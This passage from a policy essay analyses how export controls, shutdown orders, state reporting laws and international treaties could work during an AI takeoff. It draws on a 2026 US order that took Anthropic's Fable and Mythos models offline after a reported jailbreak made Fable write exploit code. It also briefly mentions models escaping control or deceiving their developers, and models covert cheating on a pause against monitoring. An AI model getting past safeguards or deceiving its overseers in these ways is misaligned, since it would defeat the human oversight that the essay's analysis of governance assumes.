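The regulator acted late, but buyers had also stopped needing the machines it controlled. Raising the limits kept the most powerful machines under control and may have preserved an American lead. It did not stop nuclear weapons designers from getting the computing power they needed, because that amount stayed fixed as the limits rose.

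AI chips are easier to control than the computers covered by the old MTOPS limits, because they come from fewer factories and the best ones are not consumer goods. But Chinese companies are again buying permitted hardware in bulk. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card. A fixed compute threshold for AI may also fail sooner than the MTOPS limits did, because chips are getting faster while the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

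### Which controls work at which speed?

Flow controls are strongest in a slow takeoff. Cutting off new chips would slow a developer more with each year, and governments could also refuse permits for data centres and power stations. But the United States and its allies would need to keep control of the supply chain, and five or more years would give China time to build more of its own. On-chip limits might be ready before the takeoff ended if companies started developing them at the beginning. Training thresholds could work if regulators revised them at least once a year, but even small clusters might be able to train dangerous models by the end.

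In a medium takeoff, controls on the flow of new chips still matter if chip production is driving progress or if takeoff lasts for years. In an 18-month software-driven takeoff, even a complete ban on new chips would not halve the speed of research until the end, after most of the danger in Gan's model had begun. Controls on chip use would be more effective, provided governments already knew where the chips were and had the legal power to inspect or shut down data centres. Governments probably could not create those powers during takeoff, since Washington took four years to extend its rules to rented chips. A threshold would need revising every few weeks, so regulators would do better to apply rules to every large cluster, whatever its owner said it was training.

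New flow controls would have little effect in a fast takeoff. A ban imposed on the first day of takeoff would slow research by about 14 per cent after four months, and the Netherlands and Taiwan would lose most of their influence because the developer could complete the takeoff using the chips it already had. Thresholds could still identify in advance which developers to watch, but new thresholds would be obsolete before they took effect. The country that hosts the data centres could still turn them off, but its officials would have to recognise within weeks that takeoff had begun and be willing to interrupt every other service running on the same chips.

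## What can governments see and stop directly?

A government can also order a developer to stop. The United States did this to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of the world's most capable models went offline everywhere about a day after officials first heard of a problem. Few other measures work as quickly. But officials can stop only what they know about, and their orders can cover only what the law allows.

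### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations that defend software. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

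On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a company source, at 1 p.m. they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

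The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether in Beijing, London or Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both down for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

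The company's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). He also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the controls. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

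American officials needed about a day to hear of the problem, decide what to do and see the order take effect, which is less than 1 per cent of a four-month takeoff. Lifting the order took 18 days, which would be about 15 per cent. The European Commission will have needed five or six months just to open a case over OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

Anthropic obeyed even though it thought the order unjustified. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

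### What the government obtained

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed Anthropic's three commitments, which were to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, had represented a company that sued over the order.

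Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. For a government worried about takeoff, the early access is probably more useful than the filter.

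The order also influenced Anthropic's competitors. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Only weeks earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to share models up to 30 days before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

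### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can send one without consulting the public, and it had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

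The main doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Paris can get an answer from the model, but its weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Another doubt is that the military intelligence rule covers only particular countries, while the order also applied to Canadians and Britons.

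The government could reply that access gives away some of the technology, since foreign laboratories can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from them.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He thought export law best fit the model weights and might also cover answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. A ban on all foreign use would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block only the dangerous answers.

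No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company with Canadian developers working in Canada, sued the US on 23 June (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026), but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access.

### What the order did not reach

Export law governs what reaches foreigners, so the order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using either model to write code, run experiments or train a successor. Inside the company, it restricted only foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that they might include researchers needed to fix the problem.

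During a takeoff, an order cutting off a developer's customers could even speed up research. Suppose half of the developer's chips serve customers and the other half run research. If the developer responds to the order by moving the customer chips to research, its research compute doubles. Under Gan's square-root assumption, research would then run about 40 per cent faster.

A government that wanted to stop the research itself would need a different legal power. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It is unclear whether the Act, or emergency powers, would let a president halt work that a company does on its own computers for its own use.

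The order also did not cover other developers. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado notes that a government can switch off only models that a company hosts within that government's reach. For open-weight models, the useful time to intervene is before release, and stopping models hosted abroad may require sanctions or other international remedies.

### What developers have to report

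Officials learned about the jailbreak because Amazon could test a model that was already on sale. No outsider could have tested a model that its developer used only internally. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five leading developers before release, but *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts the center's staff at about 30.

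Three American states have made some reporting compulsory.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 or 2028; summaries differ |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months | Every three months | Every three months |
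| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |

Pozza, Scott and White compare the California and New York deadlines. The rules on internal use come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). All three states expect the summaries quarterly unless the developer agrees a different reasonable schedule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the main Illinois duties start in 2028, while the trade publication The Paypers says the law takes effect at the start of 2027. California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

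These duties cover internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that an Illinois incident report must state whether internal use was involved. But a company whose AI began doing research five times as fast would have nothing to report until its next quarterly summary, because an acceleration in research is not an incident. California's definition covers events such as a model that escapes control and kills someone, or one that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

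That summary would also rest on the company's own risk assessment, and METR has already faulted one by Anthropic. Illinois's auditors may help, but they will check whether a developer complies with the law rather than measure how fast its AI is improving.

Penalties are also small. The same late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, far less than a developer might gain from a month's lead. The reports go to state agencies, but an order like June's has to come from the federal government. California may forward the reports, but that extra step slows the response.

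### A 72-hour deadline during takeoff

The faster AI progresses, the more can happen before a fixed reporting deadline. If progress becomes eight times as fast, a developer with 15 days to file a report can make as much progress before the report is due as it would previously have made in 120 days.

| Time before officials must hear | At twice the old pace | At eight times | At thirty times |
|---|---|---|---|
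| 72 hours | 6 days' progress | 24 days | 3 months |
| 15 days | 1 month | 4 months | 15 months |
| Three months | 6 months | 2 years | 7½ years |
| One year | 2 years | 8 years | 30 years |

METR estimates that Anthropic is now moving at twice the old pace. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would be eight times as fast as the old pace at the start of full automation. The figure of thirty times illustrates how much further progress might accelerate.

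The reporting deadline is only part of the delay. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which could be long after the incident. Once the report arrives, officials still have to understand it.

Quarterly summaries could miss most of a fast takeoff. Suppose a four-month takeoff follows Gan's path and a summary is due after one month. By then AI has made only about 7 per cent of its total gain, so the summary may look unremarkable. The next one is due as the takeoff ends. If the first summary is due after three months, officials have about ten days to act before AI reaches half its total gain. An order that takes one day would still be in time, provided officials read the summary, believe it and have the legal power to stop the research.

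### The risks of acting within a day

Officials who act within a day have little time to find out whether an alarm is justified. Anthropic later gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the one exploit in the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

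Anthropic had an interest in those results. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The government has published no evidence that would let outsiders tell which account is right. But Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers agreed that even Fable's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, a worldwide shutdown looks disproportionate.

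Fast orders also let officials favour some companies over others. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick chose which organisations got Mythos back and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An official said no other model had reached Mythos's level, which would justify singling out Anthropic. But the complaint came from Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

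The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that this history led some people to suspect deliberate targeting. Kessler said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that it had not gone through the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications receive.

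A short review could prevent some mistakes. Rasser proposes giving an independent agency up to 72 hours to check a specific alarm against tests it has already run. The agency could then order a temporary remedy suited to the danger, such as a patch or narrower access. The order would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

Suppose officials receive 20 alarms a year and two are real. If they shut down a model after every alarm, and each mistaken shutdown takes 18 days to undo, the 18 mistakes cause 324 days of needless shutdowns. Reviewing each alarm first, and catching nine in ten of the false ones, cuts this to about 32 days but leaves the two dangerous models running for three more days each. The review is worth that delay in a slow takeoff. The choice is harder when progress is eight times as fast, because three days then bring as much progress as 24 days in the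 slow takeoff.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The earlier dispute shows how long courts can take to review such decisions. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

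The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models makes it a dangerous supplier. A military that has built a model into its operations does not want the developer to change or restrict it while those operations are underway. Anthropic argues that the government punished it for stating its views. Dozens of researchers at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, saying that current AI cannot safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*.

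In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's security argument. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

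The government has a reasonable claim to choose suppliers it can rely on, but a much weaker one to punish a supplier for its opinions. The rulings differ partly over which of these the government was doing. If a four-month takeoff had begun with the designation, it would have ended before either ruling.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

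The Chinese draft therefore leaves out remote access, which the American order covered although the authority to do so was disputed. The draft could still greatly affect countries that want to run Chinese models in their own data centres. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. Officials would learn from registration what is leaving the country, but, as with the American order, they would learn little about research that stays inside a laboratory.

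### American encryption, 1991–2000

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and in practice most could sell only products with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a Data Encryption Standard key has roughly 65,000 times as many.

In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for strong encryption. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. US export rules covered software but not printed books, so volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version's printed code and rebuilt the program lawfully.

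The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish encryption code, and in May 1999 an appeals court held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never became final. Foreign companies were also making their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

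The US government relaxed its encryption export rules in stages. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail encryption of any strength after a technical review, and it largely lifted restrictions on published source code. By then foreigners could get strong encryption without American permission, so faster licensing would not have restored the government's control.

For years, the rules led American companies to sell weaker versions of their software abroad. The rules continued to do harm even after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could break.

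Open-weight models resemble the encryption software PGP in that governments cannot recall copies once they spread. A hosted model like Fable is easier to control because it runs on its provider's servers, but customers can still switch to a foreign model that is nearly as good. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. That is probably right over several years, but less clear over a few months, when rivals might not have time to catch up.

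### Orders at each takeoff speed

A frontier developer's home government has its best chance of using this lever well in a slow takeoff. It would receive at least 20 quarterly summaries, auditors could learn what to look for, and courts could correct mistaken or vindictive orders. Legislators could write a law that covers internal research. The main weakness is that capable open-weight models would spread beyond the reach of any order, much as encryption did.

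In an 18-month takeoff, the same government would receive about six summaries and perhaps one or two audits. It could still stop a hosted model in a day, but the courts might not finish reviewing the order before takeoff ended. The outcome would depend heavily on whether Congress had already defined what officials may stop and what evidence they need.

A fast takeoff leaves a government time to issue an order but little else. A government with inspectors or live data inside an AI company could act within days, while one that relied on quarterly summaries might not learn of the takeoff until it was nearly over. Officials might also hesitate to stop a model they use themselves. The Next Web reports that the National Security Agency kept using Mythos while the administration opposed wider civilian access to it.

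Other governments have far less direct power at any speed. They can order a local office or data centre to stop, but they cannot enter a laboratory in California. In June they also lost some of their ability to inspect models, because the American order cut off Britain's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models. In a slow takeoff they could build up their own testing bodies and negotiate guaranteed access. In a medium one they would depend on agreements already in place, and in a fast one they would mostly have to persuade Washington or Beijing to act.

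## When can treaties hold during a takeoff?

A government with no frontier developer can seek a treaty with the governments that have one. They have to finish negotiating before AI has advanced too far for the treaty to matter. Once it is signed, the treaty stays enforceable only while each member can discover cheating early enough to respond, so even a treaty signed in time can become unenforceable a few years later.

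Past negotiations give a rough idea of how long agreement takes. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for 30 months before signing SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles, in 1972. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took a little over nine months, and the treaty entered into force 15 months later. It is harder to estimate how long an AI treaty would stay enforceable, because nobody has tried one.

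### A pause between a leader and a follower

Gan built the model behind the 18-month takeoff path to study this problem. In the model, two countries agree to stop capability research and continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind the leader. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas, at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and the follower's own research supplies the rest.

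If only the leader stopped, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and fades as it closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own, slower research. In a simplified version of the model, the follower catches up in

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion closes 13 per cent of the gap a month and starts out four times as fast as the follower's own research, T is about 12.

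When both countries pause, the main danger in the model is that the follower secretly resumes research. The leader has to find out and restart its own research before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available the response window, which is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

The window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. In the model, compute doubles every six months. Under the square-root assumption, a secret programme that starts 12 months into the pause therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and one that starts after 24 months does it four times as fast, while the gap to close stays the same. Diffusion does not speed up with compute, so the window shrinks less than fourfold, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. An inspector could not detect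 this change by comparing the two countries' best models.

### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Whether the countries keep the agreement depends on what they gain from it. In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly without being caught in time. A country that is caught in time gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery within the window reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

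A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to give the same chance of discovery, and monitoring costs money. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on it, because cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each of them than a race.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
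| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain from cooperation runs out at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the gain runs out earlier, at month 10.9.

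These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and a fixed 12-month window for responding to a leader that cheats. The 18-month takeoff, six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the diffusion rate to fit them. The finding that growing compute shortens the follower's catch-up time does not depend on the payoffs Gan chose.

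The model's standard for success is also low. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, a burden more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

A follower that cheats successfully might still not win. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly advances from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because the follower can use it to gain a military advantage.

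The threat to restart may not be believable either. Gan's full scenario puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 per cent, so the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than race. In this scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race less dangerous and before the window becomes too short.

Rivals with similar compute have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too quick for an agreement to hold at the original monitoring cost. Export controls that slow China's research could therefore make a treaty easier to enforce, but they might also make China less willing to sign one.

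The length of takeoff hardly affects Gan's result, because chips accumulate at the same rate during the pause. With a 36-month takeoff, cooperation lasts until month 19.1 instead of 18.9. But Gan kept the follower six months behind in both versions and did not test a takeoff of only a few months, which would be shorter than that lag.

Countries could slow the decline by agreeing to verified safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and moves the end from month 18.9 to month 25.5. They could also stop adding chips, which in Gan's equations would stop the window from shrinking.

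### Plan A and the proposed ban

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a recommendation written as a story. According to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments in the story agree in 2029 to bring AI under joint control, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. If they had not acted, it would have arrived in 2030.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the arrangement. The two governments locate existing chips, take joint control of new ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. After a temporary halt to training, companies continue building better models under a ceiling that the two countries raise together. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and use those systems for safety research.

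MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop progress much earlier, before AI can automate AI research. It is meant to keep takeoff from starting, whereas Plan A would stretch takeoff over several years.

| | Plan A | MIRI's proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A shared ceiling on capability, with frontier training only in audited data centres | A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, approval for those above 10²², and a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence |
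| Verification | Declared chips, mutual audits, and published research | Chip tracking, monitoring of chip use, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |
| Response to a breach | Each side can cause the loss of the other's newest data centres | Sanctions, and disruption of the forbidden project if necessary |
| Expected life | About a decade, ending in superintelligence | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades |

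The training limit in MIRI's proposal is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. In November 2025, they thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that better algorithms could weaken it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations can now achieve what took 10²⁵ in November 2025.

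The proposals differ most on how long a deal can last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted only a couple of years before the United States left. Plan A is therefore meant to finish the safety research before the agreement collapses. Scher and colleagues think AI safety research is too immature to justify any such schedule.

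*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says a full shutdown would be preferable if the deal were expected to be stable and building more capable AI early would do little for safety. It also says a shutdown would be unlikely to last much more than a decade.

Gan's model is a problem for Plan A, which includes a five-year pause and keeps adding data centres. Plan A's proposed solution is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where each rival could seize the other's. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could take them. This could deter an open breach, but it would do nothing about a secret one until someone discovered it. Co-author Thomas Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if verification and destruction are both reliable.

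### Hidden chips

Alexander reports that Plan A expects investigators to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because data centres are large and manufacturers keep customer records. Plan A calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence in secret.

That is plausible if the hidden share is that small. Under Gan's square-root assumption, a project with 1.5 per cent of a country's compute would do research at about 12 per cent of the speed of a full national effort, so it would need about eight years to do what the full effort does in one. Gan's follower catches up much sooner, but it has to close only a six-month gap and diffusion helps it.

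The estimate of 98.5 per cent may be too high. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a manufacturer's records do not show where a smuggled chip ended up. Even 1.5 per cent of China's stock at that time would have equalled about 30,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a day. A hidden cluster of that size could be used to break a ban on training long before it could carry out a whole takeoff.

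*Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A covert project would also go much faster if it stole a capable model. Without a deal, Plan A's forecast has only two months between AI that outperforms top experts and superintelligence. The risk of theft is one reason the plan requires companies to publish their research but keep their model weights secret.

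Inspectors also have to distinguish harmless AI activity from dangerous activity, which Aaron Scher acknowledges is hard in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's proposal. Plan A's monitoring devices are not ready either, and Alexander estimates that they are one to two years away.

### Can a treaty limit ideas?

Chip controls would fail if someone discovered how to build superintelligence on modest hardware. One critic of Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, expects researchers to find such a method and thinks compulsory publication would spread it worldwide. The critic would restrict what researchers may publish or teach, as governments already do with nuclear weapons.

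Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but said the authors were open to restrictions if they gained political support. Another participant pointed out that the treaty might fail even if efficient methods were kept secret. If only the US and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

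Plan A tries to make discovering new algorithms less profitable by requiring companies to publish what they find. A defender of the plan argued that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The gains measured up to 2023 mostly fit that claim, but they are weaker evidence about methods that AI researchers might discover later.

MIRI's proposal would ban the dangerous research directly. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to it, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Monitoring people would become much less useful once AI could do the research, because inspectors would have to watch the chips instead. The ban is therefore more practical before takeoff than during it.

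### Other objections to Plan A

A reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that millions of AI systems could work at the level of top human experts for years without producing superintelligence. Plan A relies on secure data centres, constant monitoring and limits on training to prevent that outcome. These measures might work, but they would have to work for five years against systems more capable than most of the people guarding them.

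Others fear that joint control by Washington and Beijing would become authoritarian. One author, responding to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, conceded that the governments could switch to a worse version, but said the same was true of the alternatives, and added that Plan A would at least spread frontier AI among more companies and countries. That would limit the power of any single company, though the two governments would still hold a veto over everyone else.

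In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz calls disbelief in near-term superintelligence the loudest objection to the plan and in some ways the best. If takeoff will be slow without intervention, Plan A imposes large burdens to solve a smaller problem. The plan is easier to defend if it is prepared now and adopted when there is strong evidence of acceleration, but waiting for that evidence leaves less time to negotiate.

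### The leaders' statement of September 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It remained open to others, and a day later the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

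The statement calls on companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

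The agreement is not binding. It sets no deadline, provides no money and creates no penalty, and testing is mandatory only if a government passes a law requiring it. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The Netherlands signed and can withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but most of the other signatories have much less influence.

*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) is a response for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against an AI race. Brakel welcomed the proposed institution as a first step and urged countries to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China. This investment is among the most useful preparations governments could make without either country's agreement, because Gan's model suggests that cheaper monitoring would make a pause last longer.

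*Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Shared warnings could help a future treaty body notice a takeoff sooner, but a pledge to test models does not oblige anyone to stop building them.

### Balloons and warheads

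Rapid technological change has undone arms agreements before. In July 1899, governments at the Hague peace conference agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". William Crozier, an American delegate, had proposed the time limit because better aircraft might one day be accurate enough to shorten wars.

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, and the ban expired in 1905. When a second conference renewed it in 1907, France, Germany and Russia refused to join. An Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War.

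The 1899 balloon ban was worded broadly enough to cover aeroplanes. It failed because governments had given up a weapon that was of little use at the time and wanted it back once it became valuable. Countries may similarly find it easy to renounce superintelligence while it seems distant. A treaty signed then would need a longer term than the balloon ban, and it would have to give members a reason to stay as superintelligence became more tempting.

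SALT I failed to contain the arms race for a different reason. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, including 1,054 on land in the United States and about 1,600 in the Soviet Union, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By 1975 the United States had put missiles with three separately aimed warheads in 550 of its land-based launchers. The same 1,054 launchers could then deliver 2,154 warheads without violating the treaty. The Soviet Union followed, and its total stock of strategic warheads more than doubled between 1972 and 1980.

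The negotiators knew about multiple warheads, which the United States had begun to deploy in 1970. But Washington did not want to give up its lead, and satellites could count launchers, not the warheads inside a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cut strategic warheads, and to let inspectors count them, in the START treaty of 1991.

A treaty that counted chips could fail in the same way, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but research is much harder to count than chips. Plan A accepts that algorithms will improve and limits the capability of the resulting models. Limiting capability is closer to what matters, provided inspectors can measure it and no one hides a better model.

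### How the Montreal Protocol got stricter

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a treaty that keeps up with new evidence. In 1987 its members agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the most important ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

They could do this quickly because the treaty lets members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without every parliament having to ratify the change. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, with safeguards for both rich and poor countries. The new limit binds every member six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it.

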